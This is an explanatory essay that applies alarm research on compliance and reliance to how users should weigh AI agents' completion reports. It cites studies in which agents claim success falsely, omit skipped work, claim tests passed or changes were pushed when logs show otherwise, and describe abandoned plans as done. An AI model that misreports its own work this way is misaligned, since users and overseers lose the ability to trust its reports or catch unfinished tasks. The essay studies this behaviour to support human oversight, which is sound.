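# Trusting an AI agent's report that a task is done

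## Trusting an alarm and trusting its silence

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a file editor, a command line or a browser. When it stops, it writes the user a completion report, a message about what it did and what resulted. The software around the agent also keeps an execution log, a record of each tool call and its result that the agent doesn't write. The report may not match the log. Suppose a user asks an agent to copy 212 invoices into a folder she shares with her accountant, and the completion report reads: "All 212 invoices are now in the shared folder." The folder holds only 198, and the execution log contains 14 permission errors, one for each missing invoice, all recorded before the agent wrote the report.

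With only the message to go on, she has to decide whether to open the folder and count. People who work with alarms face a similar decision whenever the alarm is quiet. They can take the silence to mean that all is well, or they can check the machine. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have terms for this decision and have studied it in experiments, most of them with simulated cockpits, production lines and inspection tasks.

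Joachim Meyer, a human-factors researcher then at Ben-Gurion University in Israel, drew the distinction on which this work rests. In *Effects of Warning Validity and Proximity on Responses to Warnings* (2001), he gave students a visual detection task that resembled controlling a production process, along with an on-off warning indicator. He varied how valid the warnings were and how close the indicator was to what the students had to judge. The students partly adjusted to the warnings' validity, but they kept responding to invalid ones throughout the experiment. Meyer thought the results hinted that trust in a warning system has two dimensions, which he named compliance and reliance. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), he built a general analysis of hazard warnings around these two dimensions.

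Compliance means acting as though something is wrong because a warning came. Reliance, used here in a much narrower sense than usual, means acting as though nothing is wrong because no warning came. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) describes the two by where a pilot looks. A highly compliant pilot drops other work and turns to the system gauges as soon as the alert sounds. A reliant pilot leaves the gauges alone while the alert is silent, assuming it would sound if a reading went out of range.

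### Four outcomes and two predictive values

An alarm either sounds or stays silent, and a fault is either present or not, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a machine runs for 1,000 hours and has a fault in 50 of them. The alarm sounds in 40 of those 50 hours and in 95 of the 950 hours without a fault.

| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds | 40 hits | 95 false alarms | 135 |
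| Alarm is silent | 10 misses | 855 correct silences | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of warnings that are true. Here it is 40/135, about 30%. The negative predictive value, or NPV, is the share of silences during which nothing is in fact wrong: 855/865, about 99%. Both run along the rows of the table. The more familiar measures of an alarm run down the columns: this one has a hit rate of 80% (40 of 50 faults) and a false-alarm rate of 10% (95 of 950 fault-free hours). Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, a dissertation that reviews this literature, points out that Bayes' theorem takes one pair to the other once the base rate, the share of hours with a fault, is known. With hit rate *h*, false-alarm rate *f* and base rate *b*:

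PPV = *hb* / (*hb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

NPV = (1 − *f*)(1 − *b*) / ((1 − *f*)(1 − *b*) + (1 − *h*)*b*)

PPV and NPV depend heavily on the base rate. On a worse machine, with a fault in 500 of its 1,000 hours, the same alarm catches 400 faults, misses 100 and sounds falsely 50 times. PPV rises to 89% and NPV falls to 82%, though the alarm is the same. A high NPV can also mean very little. An alarm with a dead battery would have an NPV of 95% on the first machine, because that machine is fine 95% of the time. When the working alarm is silent, the chance of a fault on that machine falls from 5% to about 1.2%.

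A designer can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold at which the alarm goes off. Wickens and Colcombe note in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) that designers usually set it low because they expect a missed fault to do more harm than a false alarm. Real hazards are also rare, which pushes PPV down further. They add that in some systems that warn air traffic controllers of converging aircraft, well over half of alarms may be false. So it is not unusual that the alarm in the table is mostly wrong when it sounds, even though it is nearly always right when it is silent.

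Meyer's normative result, meaning his account of what an ideal decision-maker would do, is that compliance should depend only on PPV and reliance only on NPV. *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) states it in almost those words. The result follows from the rows. Someone who hears the alarm is in the top row, and the bottom row has no bearing on whether this alarm is true. Someone who hears nothing is in the bottom row, which does not include the 95 false alarms. Each decision uses only one of the two probabilities, however serious a fault would be and however much effort it takes to check the machine.

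That gives a testable prediction. If false alarms become more common while misses stay as rare as before, people should respond to alarms less readily but go on ignoring the machine when it is silent, just as before. The prediction assumes that people know the two values or can learn them. Someone who hears an unfamiliar alarm go off for nothing six times in a morning might reasonably wonder whether the sensor works at all, and so doubt its silences too.

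### How false alarms spoil the silence

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, a 2006 technical report whose journal version appeared in 2007, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested the prediction with 32 undergraduates at the University of Illinois. Each participant used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a gauge that took some mental arithmetic to read. The gauge went out of its safe range on 40 of 80 trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 faults but also sounded on 32 of the 40 trials without a fault. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 faults. The researchers told participants which way their alarm erred.

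In the third group, silence always meant there was no fault (NPV was 100%), but only 40 of 72 alarms were correct (PPV was 56%). A participant who followed Meyer's norm would have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. Dixon and colleagues tested for this in the joystick task by measuring tracking error only in the opening seconds of each trial, before any fault or alarm. Mean error was 243 in the group with false alarms and 182 in the group with misses, against roughly 100 to 130 for participants with a perfect alarm or none. The difference between the false-alarm and miss groups was not statistically significant. The difference between the false-alarm and perfect-alarm groups was significant, and it also appeared on trials with no alarm and no fault. Participants in the false-alarm group were watching the gauge during silence, when they could safely have ignored it.

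Compliance also suffered, as expected. The false-alarm group took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds with a perfect alarm, presumably because they checked the gauge first. They also ended up worse at telling faults from normal readings than people who had no alarm. The group whose alarm missed four faults in five responded in 0.37 seconds when it did sound, about as fast as the group with the perfect alarm.

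Eye-tracking data from the same laboratory had suggested this a year earlier. Wickens and colleagues had 39 student pilots fly a simulated unmanned aircraft while finding targets on the ground and watching for ten system failures. In quiet stretches, pilots with a perfect alert spent 5.7% of their viewing time on the system gauges. The figure was 11.3% with an alert prone to false alarms, close to the 13.0% with no alert, and 18.6% with an alert prone to misses. When an alert sounded during busy periods, pilots with the false-alarm-prone system took 16 seconds to look at the gauges, compared with 4 to 4.5 seconds for pilots with the perfect or miss-prone alert. The researchers suggest that false alarms made pilots distrust the alert in general. That may be so, but the false-alarm-prone alert also missed one failure in ten, so some of the extra looking was justified.

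Both experiments leave room for doubt, because an alarm that often sounds falsely also sounds more often overall. Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations for the loss of reliance. The first is distraction, since the false-alarm condition had far more noises than any other. The second is previewing. The alarm went off on 72 of 80 trials, so participants could be nearly certain they would have to judge one, and it made sense to prepare by glancing at the gauge early, whether or not they trusted silence. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation, because participants who had looked ahead should have answered faster, and these answered more slowly. The third is salience. A false alarm is annoying and immediately obvious, while a miss may not be noticed until the trial is over, if at all. False alarms may therefore shape a person's overall opinion of the system, which would also affect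 how they respond to its silence.

A study by Wiczorek and colleagues removes much of this ambiguity. Sixty students looked at blurred images of nine digits for two seconds each and decided whether the digit 3 was among them, a rough stand-in for luggage screening. In two of the four blocks, a coloured cue appeared before every image, red for "threat" and green for "no threat". Participants therefore saw a green cue where an ordinary alarm would have stayed silent, and they all saw the same total number of cues. They gained or lost ten points on every response and learned after each trial whether they had been right. The cues made both kinds of error in every condition, whereas the alarms used by Dixon and colleagues had made only one kind.

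The researchers tested whether NPV affects compliance by holding PPV at 90% and giving one group an NPV of 75% and another 95%. They tested whether PPV affects reliance by holding NPV at 90% and setting PPV at 75% or 95%. They measured compliance and reliance as shifts in the participant's threshold for answering "threat", relative to the blocks without cues, so zero meant the cue had no effect. Participants complied with red cues about as much when NPV was 75% as when it was 95%. But they used the green cues only when PPV was 95%, and not when it was 75%, even though 90% of green cues were correct in both groups.

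Sensing that their system was poorer does not by itself explain how the group with a PPV of 75% behaved. Lowering NPV to 75% reduced the cue's power to discriminate by exactly the same amount (from 3.03 to 1.93 on *d′*, the standard index of sensitivity in signal detection theory), yet compliance did not change. The simple version of the salience explanation also fails here, since red and green cues were equally visible and feedback revealed both kinds of error at once. Distraction and previewing hardly apply either. Half the images held a 3, so red cues must have been more common with a PPV of 75% (about 62% of images) than with one of 95% (about 47%), but a red or green cue preceded every image and there was no second task to neglect.

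Wiczorek and colleagues suggest two possible explanations. People may pay closer attention to alerts than to their absence, so errors in alerts stand out more even when the screen presents both in the same way. Or they may fear missing a threat more than wrongly reporting one, so when they lose confidence in a system for any reason, they first start checking its silences. The second explanation fits an experiment by Gérard and Manzey that they cite, in which a few misses cut reliance sharply but PPV had to fall much further before compliance dropped as much. It fits less well with their own study, where missing a threat and wrongly reporting one each lost participants ten points. Participants would have had to bring the fear with them, though a button labelled "threat" may have added to it.

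In all four conditions, participants who combined the cue with their own view of the image did worse than they would have by always following the cue. In the two conditions with the better cues, their *d′* was 2.05 in the first cued block and 2.39 in the second, while the cue alone would have given 3.03.

### Whether misses lower compliance

The studies disagree about the reverse effect, that of misses on compliance. *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation* (Rice, 2009) had participants search aerial photographs for weapons with an aid that was prone either to false alarms or to misses, at reliabilities from 55% to 100%. False alarms mainly lowered compliance and misses mainly lowered reliance, but each also lowered the other response by a small, statistically significant amount. These results fit neither a single level of trust, which would make each type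 of error lower both responses equally, nor two independent ones, which would confine each type of error to one response. *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Rice and Hunt, 2009), which used a similar task, concluded that only a model with more than one process could account for what participants did.

Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, found no spillover. Their 88 participants flew a simulated aircraft with a signalling system that was 90% or 60% reliable and whose errors were mostly false alarms or mostly misses. The false-alarm rate affected only compliance and the miss rate affected only reliance, as Meyer's norm prescribes. Participants' questionnaire ratings of trust helped to explain the link between false alarms and compliance, but did not seem to explain the link between misses and reliance. They therefore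 argue that compliance and reliance are two kinds of behaviour and do not reflect two kinds of trust, which is a reason for caution about inferring a state of mind from a response time.

Some of the disagreement probably arises because the studies differed in how easily they could detect an effect. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the miss-prone alarm was never false, participants knew this, and they agreed with every alarm, so compliance was already at its ceiling. The comparison also included only seven people in one group (the researchers had dropped an eighth for very poor tracking) and eight in the other, with only eight alarms per person in the miss-prone condition. Wiczorek and colleagues avoided the ceiling but had about fifteen people per condition, too few to rule out an effect as small as the one Rice reported. None of this explains why Chancey and Handley, who had more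 participants than either study, found no effect of false alarms on reliance.

Wickens and Colcombe gave student pilots a traffic alert that made ten misses and ten false alarms in one experiment, and four misses and sixteen false alarms in the next. Compliance fell, but performance on the concurrent tracking task improved. The improvement fits Meyer's norm, which calls for more reliance when NPV rises. The lower threshold had removed misses as well as adding false alarms, so by their counts PPV fell from 78% to 72% while NPV rose from 71% to 82%. Because moving a threshold changes both values, neither an experiment of this kind nor a person's experience with a real alarm whose threshold has been adjusted can isolate the effect of false alarms on reliance.

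The evidence for the main effects is stronger than the evidence for the spillovers. In a meta-analysis of published studies, Schuler found that people obeyed alarms without checking them more often as PPV rose (regression coefficient 0.74), and let silences pass unchecked more often as NPV rose (0.89). In his own experiment, with 125 participants in five conditions, people adapted to the two values independently. So people learn roughly how reliable each signal is. The evidence for a possible spillover from false alarms to reliance is stronger than for one from misses to compliance, but neither has appeared in every study that looked for it.

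Researchers have since applied the same two measures to advice from AI systems. In *Knowing When to Pass*, participants decided whether to bet on their team in a series of basketball games, with recommendations from an AI of high or low reliability. Following a recommendation to bet counted as compliance, and following one to hold back counted as reliance. Higher reliability again raised reliance but had no effect on compliance. Participants also gave the advice less weight than it deserved.

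## How a report of success fits the alarm model

The AI in the basketball experiment advised on games it had no part in, whereas an agent's completion report is about the agent's own work. The report is also often of success, while an alarm signals only problems. To apply the findings on alarms to completion reports, one first has to decide which reports correspond to the alarm and which to its silence.

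A success report is a completion report that presents the task as done, either by saying so or by not mentioning anything left undone. In a failure report, the agent admits that it did not do all or part of the task. A false success report is a success report on a task that the agent did not do as asked, like the message about the 212 invoices. A user accepts a report when she treats the task as done because of the report.

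### Success as silence

People install alarms to detect conditions that call for action. For a user who has handed over a task, that condition is the task being undone, because she then has to repair the work, give it back to the agent or do it herself. A failure report therefore corresponds to the alarm going off, and acting on it is compliance. A success report corresponds to the alarm staying silent, which means she need do nothing, and accepting it is reliance. A false success report is a miss, and a failure report on a task the agent completed is a false alarm.

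A success report can fit the alarm model even though it isn't silent. In an experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, people's use of a green cue was scored as reliance because the cue indicated that there was no threat. Agents may also report success by default. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) examines embodied agents, which move through an environment and handle objects in it. These agents sometimes reported success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the situation, or they may have used the report as a standard way to exit, whatever had happened. If the second explanation is right, the user gets "done" when nothing has triggered an admission of failure, just as she gets silence when nothing has triggered an alarm.

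Suppose an agent takes on 100 tasks and fails 20 of them. It correctly reports 8 of the failures, and it wrongly reports failure on 2 tasks that it completed.

| | Task not done | Task done | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure report | 8 hits | 2 false alarms | 10 |
| Success report | 12 misses | 78 correct silences | 90 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Of the 10 failure reports, 8 are true, so the PPV is 80%. Of the 90 success reports, 78 are true, so the NPV is 86.7%. The other 12 success reports (13.3%) are false, and they make up 60% of the agent's failures. The two percentages are easy to confuse. A user reading a success report needs the 13.3%, because the 60% applies only to tasks the agent failed, and she doesn't know whether hers is one of them. The report lowers the chance that her task is undone from 20% to 13.3%, a reduction of one third.

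In *CURA*, Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) ran a real agent on 361 tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark of jobs in ordinary desktop applications, and it fully solved 290. It claimed success on 331 tasks, and 64 of those claims (19.3%) were false. It never reported failure. The other 30 runs ended without a claim, 23 of them on tasks it had solved. Since the agent failed 19.7% of all the tasks, a claim of success barely changed the chance that a task was done. The claim worked like the alarm with the dead battery, and its NPV was 81% only because the agent usually succeeded.

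The agent's instructions were partly responsible. They limited failure reports to unrecoverable errors and barred the agent from second-guessing an earlier stage that had judged the task feasible. On four tasks the agent correctly wrote in its reasoning that the task was infeasible, then deferred to the earlier judgment. Instructions like these have the same effect as a very high alarm threshold. A weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, solved only 32.1% of the same tasks, and 44.9% of its success claims were true. Its claims deserved much less trust than the stronger agent's but were more informative, because they at least shifted the odds that a task was done.

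An agent in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) claimed in all 54 cycles of a task that its latest change would raise a conversion rate. The rate did not rise in 56% of the cycles, and because the agent always made the same claim, a reader couldn't use it to tell those cycles from the others.

*AutoformBench* (2026) found almost the opposite. Nine models tried to prove 341 mathematical statements in Lean, a language in which software can check a proof. They failed in about 45% of runs, yet only 10 of their 2,969 recorded reports were wrong. All 10 claimed success when the grader had not accepted the proof, and they made up fewer than 1% of the success reports. The reports were probably this accurate because the agents could run a proof checker before reporting. A user can't assume that a report from an agent without such a tool would be nearly as accurate.

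### "Done" as the signal

One could also treat "done" as the signal. The event to detect is then a completed task, and accepting a success report is compliance. This reading has some merit because a success report often prompts an action. For example, the user with the invoices might write to her accountant that the folder is ready.

It also fits some research on AI advice. *Knowing When to Pass* counts following a recommendation to bet as compliance. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) codes accepting correct advice as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm, so accepting a false success report would count as a false alarm. Other papers use the words more loosely. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), "reliance" means following any advice from a language model, and "over-reliance" means following bad advice.

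Swapping the labels makes the 86.7% the PPV and the 80% the NPV, but it changes neither the numbers in the table nor what an ideal user would do. Under either labeling, a user following Meyer's norm would decide whether to accept a success report by weighing the 13.3% chance that it is wrong, the effort of checking it and the consequences of being wrong. The 2 needless failure reports would not affect her decision.

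The readings differ only on the mistakes that real people make. In several of the alarm experiments, false alarms made people distrust silence, while the evidence that misses reduce compliance was weaker. If the same happens with agents, it matters which of an agent's errors people treat as false alarms.

| Change in the agent's errors | If success works as silence | If "done" works as the signal |
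|---|---|---|
| More needless failure reports, with success reports as accurate as before | Users accept fewer success reports | Little change in acceptance |
| More false success reports, with failure reports as accurate as before | Little change in the response to failure reports | Users start to doubt failure reports too |

Both readings also predict the direct effects, such as users accepting fewer success reports once they learn that more of them are false.

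A report of success seems more likely to correspond to an alarm's silence. Both explanations that Wiczorek and colleagues suggested for their result would also apply to agents' reports. When 90 reports in 100 are of success, a failure report stands out, and a user probably worries more about passing on unfinished work than about redoing finished work. Still, the asymmetry may not be fundamental. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) cites a study in which easily spotted misses and false alarms did similar damage to trust. It also notes that people may judge misses more harshly where a false alarm causes only a short delay.

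### False claims and unmentioned gaps

The agent with the invoices made the explicit false claim that all 212 were in the folder. It could have written instead, "I copied the invoices to the shared folder and sorted them by date." That could all be true with 14 invoices missing. Both are false success reports, but only in the second is the agent literally silent about the missing invoices.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, built a test on this distinction. They asked agents to review sets of files and used the tool calls to see which ones the agents had opened. When an agent had skipped some, a language model judge classified its final response as an explicit overclaim if it claimed to have read everything, an omission if it didn't mention the skipped files, or an admission if it did. The researchers count both overclaims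 and omissions as misleading. Both were common, though some models mostly overclaimed and others mostly omitted.

A study that counts only outright denials of a problem can miss false reassurance entirely. *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance* (2026) tested language models on places where an official weather alert was in force. When the models lacked the alert data, 26 of 69 responses were falsely reassuring. These responses described calm or unremarkable conditions, or stated that there was no immediate threat, but none denied that there was an alert.

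A user can check an explicit claim, for example by counting the files to see whether there are 212. To notice an omission, she has to know what the report should have contained. An alarm's silence has a definite meaning because the operator knows in advance which reading the alarm monitors and at what value it sounds. But if a completion report doesn't mention permission errors, there may have been none, or the agent may have overlooked them or thought them too minor to include.

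She could ask the agent beforehand to list every file it fails to copy, so that a report listing no failures would suggest there were none. That may help, but it isn't guaranteed to work. Smyth and colleagues asked their agents to report how they had scoped their review, and many still didn't mention the gap.

### Where the analogy breaks

Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* is about systems with sensors. Its example is a cockpit warning of ice in the carburettor, which can make an engine fail. The sensor is a separate device that the ice doesn't normally disable. An agent's report isn't separate from the agent in this way. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, observe that research on trust in automation has always dealt with displays that somebody designed, whereas the user of an agent reads the agent's own account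 of itself.

Whatever causes a failure may also cause the agent to miss it. If an agent takes "invoices" to mean only the PDF files, it will copy the PDFs, count them and report that all the invoices are in place. Kumar and colleagues describe a document-editing task in which the agent correctly carried out a plan based on mistaken assumptions about style and scored 0.29 out of 1. With the right content the same agent scored 0.99, and nothing in its behavior distinguished the two runs. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) makes the point more generally with a formal model in which even an honest self-report reveals nothing about distinctions the agent can't perceive. A success report is probably better evidence against a crash or a missing file than against a misunderstanding.

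Unlike an alarm, the agent also decides when to stop, and this affects what a failure report means. *AutoformBench* rejected very early failure reports and made the agents continue. Of the 835 runs where this happened, 118 (14%) ended in a valid proof. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 12 of 13 such runs, and Opus 4.8 in 0 of 134. The early reports count as hits because there was no proof yet when the agents wrote them. But a user who took one to mean that the task was beyond the agent would sometimes have been wrong. It was often useful to tell the agent to keep going, a response that has no real equivalent with an alarm.

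An alarm is either on or off, but a success report can make several claims. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted 20,641 claims from 5,450 final messages by coding agents, nearly four per message. The error rate depends on whether reports or claims are counted. A user quoted in *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) later found that an agent had not really updated one of 15 files, although it had reported otherwise. That could count as one miss in one report or one miss in 15 claims. If every success report in the 100-task example made ten independent claims, a 1.4% chance of each claim being false would be enough for 13.3% of the reports to contain at least one falsehood. Real claims are unlikely to be independent, but an agent can still be right about nearly every detail and often be wrong about the task.

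A report can also be mixed. If the agent writes that it copied 198 invoices and could not copy 14, that is a failure report by definition, but it also includes a claim of success. The user has to comply with the part about the 14 and decide whether to accept the part about the 198. The alarm experiments offer no guidance on mixed reports. Perhaps admitting the failure makes the claim of success more believable, whether or not it is true.

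Alarms usually monitor for rare faults and err towards sounding too often, whereas an agent can fail often and seldom admit it. The agent in the 100-task example admits 40% of its failures and wrongly reports failure on 2.5% of the tasks it completes. At those rates, if it failed 5 tasks in 100, 3% of its success reports would be wrong. If it failed 50 in 100, 38% would be wrong. The share of wrong success reports measured on easy tasks is therefore a poor guide to the share on hard ones.

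Research on alarms that miss faults is therefore more relevant than the larger body of work on false alarms. In *Operators’ Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014) had 65 students monitor engine gauges while doing two other tasks, either with no alarm or with one that caught between 68.75% and 93.75% of faults. Every alarm improved monitoring, but people with the worst one had to put in more attention and did relatively worse on another task. The agent in the 100-task example catches only 40% of its failures, well below any alarm they tested, and the agent that Kumar and colleagues ran caught none. False alarms can also change how people respond to silence, but this may seldom happen with agents because needless failure reports seem to be scarce. There were none in *AutoformBench* or from the stronger agent in *CURA*.

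Unlike an alarm horn, a completion report can include reasons and details that make a false claim more convincing. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a large preregistered experiment in which explanations made people more likely to follow a language model's answers, both correct and incorrect. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people missed small but consequential errors when they read an agent's steps with summaries in between. A display that drew attention to the steps gave useful context but could also give people reason to trust the agent too much.

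The evidence is less clear for language models that judge agents' work. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that such judges seemed to rely on confident closing language in one of its two benchmarks. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) randomly varied whether judges saw an agent's final message along with its code. The message did not make them accept more faulty code on average, and the data are hard to reconcile with an increase of more than 1 to 3.5 percentage points, depending on the judge. Random assignment makes this the better evidence about cause. But these judges could check the message against the code, unlike a user who reads only the message.

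### Errors that bring no feedback

An operator who checks the machine after a false alarm finds nothing wrong and knows at once that the alarm was false. Similarly, a user who goes to repair a task that an agent wrongly reported as failed sees that it is done. But a user who accepts a false report of success moves on, so she doesn't learn at the time that it was false. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study based on interviews or observations with 12 people, found that users who had accepted plausible outputs without much scrutiny recognised the lapse only later.

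This can badly distort a user's impression of the agent. Suppose she acts on all 10 failure reports in the 100-task example, accepts all 90 success reports, and later learns that 3 of the 12 false success reports were wrong. By acting on the failure reports, she finds both false ones and correctly estimates that 20% are false. But she estimates that only 3 in 90 success reports, or 3.3%, are false, when the true figure is 13.3%. Her low estimate gives her less reason to check success reports, and without checking them she is unlikely to correct it.

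Alarm experiments often give participants feedback after every trial, as Wiczorek and colleagues did. Users of agents find out about some errors weeks later and about others never, so Schuler's finding that people adapt to NPV may not carry over to them. Without regular feedback, needless failure reports are also easier to notice than false success reports, which are usually hard to see. Wiczorek and colleagues had tried to remove this difference in salience. If agents produced many needless failure reports, these might damage acceptance more than their number warranted.

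### How to test the mapping

No published work appears to apply compliance and reliance to agents' reports on their own tasks. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to analyse how people spot inaccurate or unfair outputs, which is close, but an output is not an account of how a task went. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) applies a related pair of terms, errors of omission (missing a problem that an aid did not flag) and errors of commission (following its incorrect advice). However, the user in that paper is a language model, and the paper examines whether the model trusts the assurances of a program that scans code for vulnerabilities. Applying compliance and reliance to agents' reports is therefore an inference from Meyer's definitions.

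An experiment could test whether the alarm model fits reports of success by adapting the design of Wiczorek and colleagues. Participants would give an agent a long series of small jobs, such as copying a batch of files, and read its report on each. They could accept the report, start a repair, or give up a few points to open the folder before deciding. In two groups, 90% of success reports would be true, and failure reports would be true 75% of the time in one group and 95% in the other. Two more groups would reverse this, with 90% of failure reports true and success reports true 75% or 95% of the time. Blocks of jobs without reports would show how often each person checked the folder when they had no report.

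If people open the folder after a success report more often when the failure reports are less accurate, the success report works like an alarm's silence. If they hesitate to act on failure reports when the success reports are less accurate, the success report works like the alarm itself. If neither happens, people follow Meyer's norm and the two readings differ only in wording. Detecting the weaker of the two spillovers would require considerably larger groups than Wiczorek and colleagues used.

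The same experiment could vary the wording, so that some false success reports made an explicit claim and others only failed to mention the missing files. It could also give half the participants feedback after every job and the rest feedback only after a check. If people adapted to the accuracy of success reports only when they got feedback after every job, the alarm findings would apply to agents only where users regularly learn how their tasks turned out.

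## What completion reports leave out and get wrong

A completion report leaves out most of what the agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured this in SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The median session had 59 tool calls, while the median final message made four claims. On average, the claims in a final message referred to 9.4% of the session's tool calls. The researchers also gave a language model only the final message and asked it to list the kinds of action the agent had taken. The lists scored an average of 0.20 for agreement with the logs, where 1 is a perfect match.

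These numbers make the reports look worse than they are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each claim to at most one tool call, so a claim to have updated 15 files counted as mentioning one edit and omitting 14. Under that rule, four claims can cover at most 4 of 59 calls, or about 7%. The reconstruction score is limited in a similar way, since a reader who correctly inferred one action from each of four claims would score only about 0.13 against a log of 59 calls. A report that listed every file the agent had opened would also be of little use. The figures mostly reflect how short the reports are, and they don't measure whether a report left out something the user needed to know, such as the 14 permission errors in the invoice example.

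A report that omits many of the agent's actions does not seem to be a warning sign. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions.

### Taking a report apart

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich sorted the claims by what they asserted. About 63% were claims that the agent had done something, 32% that some result now held, and 5% that the agent had not done something. The agent with the invoices, for example, might have made one claim of each kind: "I copied all 212 invoices to the shared folder. Your accountant can open them now. I didn't change the originals."

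In the first sentence, the agent claims an action, and the number and destination it gives could each be wrong. The log should contain the copying commands and their results. In the second, the agent claims it left the originals alone, which is true only if no logged action touched them. In the third, it claims an outcome, which the log may not confirm, because a record of copying the files doesn't show that the accountant has permission to open them. To support that claim, the agent needs to have tested the outcome, and often the log contains no such test.

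Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give several examples from claims they checked by hand. One agent reported that all tests passed, but the only commands it had run were text searches through the test files. Another reported that it had pushed its changes (uploaded them to the shared copy of the project), but its log contained no push. A third said it had created a pull request, a proposal to merge changes into a project, when it had only inspected an automated test run and read some files. By contrast, an agent that claimed to have posted a review comment had run a single command, which posted the comment.

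### Drift toward the plan

Agents often state a plan before they start work, and then depart from it. In the 2,646 sessions with a usable plan, they abandoned 28% of the planned steps on average. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to know whether the final report then described the plan or the work. They reduced the plan (*P*), the log (*L*) and the report (*R*) to sequences of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands, and calculated

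repair = LCS(*R*, *P*) / |*R*| − LCS(*R*, *L*) / |*R*|

LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in two sequences, and |*R*| is the number of steps in the report. Suppose an agent plans to read a settings file, edit the program and run the tests. It reads the file, makes two edits and stops, then reports that it edited the program and ran the tests. Both reported steps are in the plan but only one is in the log, so the repair index is 2/2 − 1/2 = 0.5. A positive value means the report matches the plan more closely than it matches the work.

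The median index across 2,327 sessions was zero, so reports had no general tendency to follow the plan. But the index rose as the work departed further from the plan (rank correlation 0.55). When agents had abandoned most of their plans, their reports usually resembled the plans more than the logs.

Part of that correlation comes from the definitions. If the agent carried out every planned step in order, any series of steps that the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the index can't be positive. The more planned steps the agent drops, the higher the index can go. Some correlation would therefore probably appear even if the reports were unrelated to the plans, and the researchers' adjustment for the lengths of the three sequences doesn't remove it. Drift toward the plan is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the correlation suggests.

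Another of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's measures failed validation. To count unsupported claims, they settled some claims by fixed rules and had a language model judge most of the rest. They checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand and agreed with only 56%. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.185. The model had accepted 67% of the claims in this sample, while they accepted only 36%. They therefore conclude only that their overall figure of 35.3% unsupported claims is probably too low. The hand-checked sample can't provide a replacement figure because it included only claims that the rules had failed to settle.

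### Four kinds of unfaithful claim

Yang, He and colleagues (2026) describe what goes wrong in more detail in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*. They also used SWE-chat, but started with cases where a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the error. They then compared each claim with the session records. They call a claim unfaithful if the records contradict it or if it goes beyond what the records establish, so an unfaithful claim can still be true. Two of them independently sorted 339 claims, with good agreement (a mean kappa of 0.757).

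| Category | Claims | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 (69.3%) | The agent claims more coverage, or a more useful result, than it achieved |
| Misreported observations | 45 (13.3%) | The agent gets a number, an action or the result of a check wrong |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 (12.4%) | The agent states a guess about a cause as fact, or gives an incorrect technical rule |
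| Misattributed evidence | 28 (8.3%) | The agent credits real work or a real result to the wrong source, object or version |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because some claims belong to two categories.

An agent can do real work and still be wrong to report that the task is done. In one case, an agent had to update a pull request whose changes were in a fork, a contributor's own copy of the project. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests, which all passed, pushed the result and reported "Done." But it had pushed to the main project instead of the fork, so the pull request the user had asked it to update was unchanged.

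A completion report can rely on good evidence about the wrong version of the code. In one case, an agent pushed a fix for a live service and reported that the service was "deployed and healthy." The deployment system had returned a healthy result, but for an older version. Later checks found the old process still running and the new build not yet started. A user who opened the service would have found it working, which would have seemed to confirm the report.

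One agent wrongly reported that a check was "all clean". It had run Biome, a program that scans code for errors and bad formatting, and filtered the output to show only lines containing the word "Checked". The remaining line showed that Biome had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent took this to mean that Biome had found no problems, when it meant only that Biome had changed nothing. A later check found a formatting error and showed that the same summary line can appear alongside error messages.

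Faulty explanations can be harder to spot because they concern causes. In one session, an agent was investigating why a program played no sound. According to an assessment it had delegated, one component might not be receiving audio. The agent stated as fact in its final report that this component produced a stream without audio. Its replacement code built successfully, but that could not show what had caused the silence.

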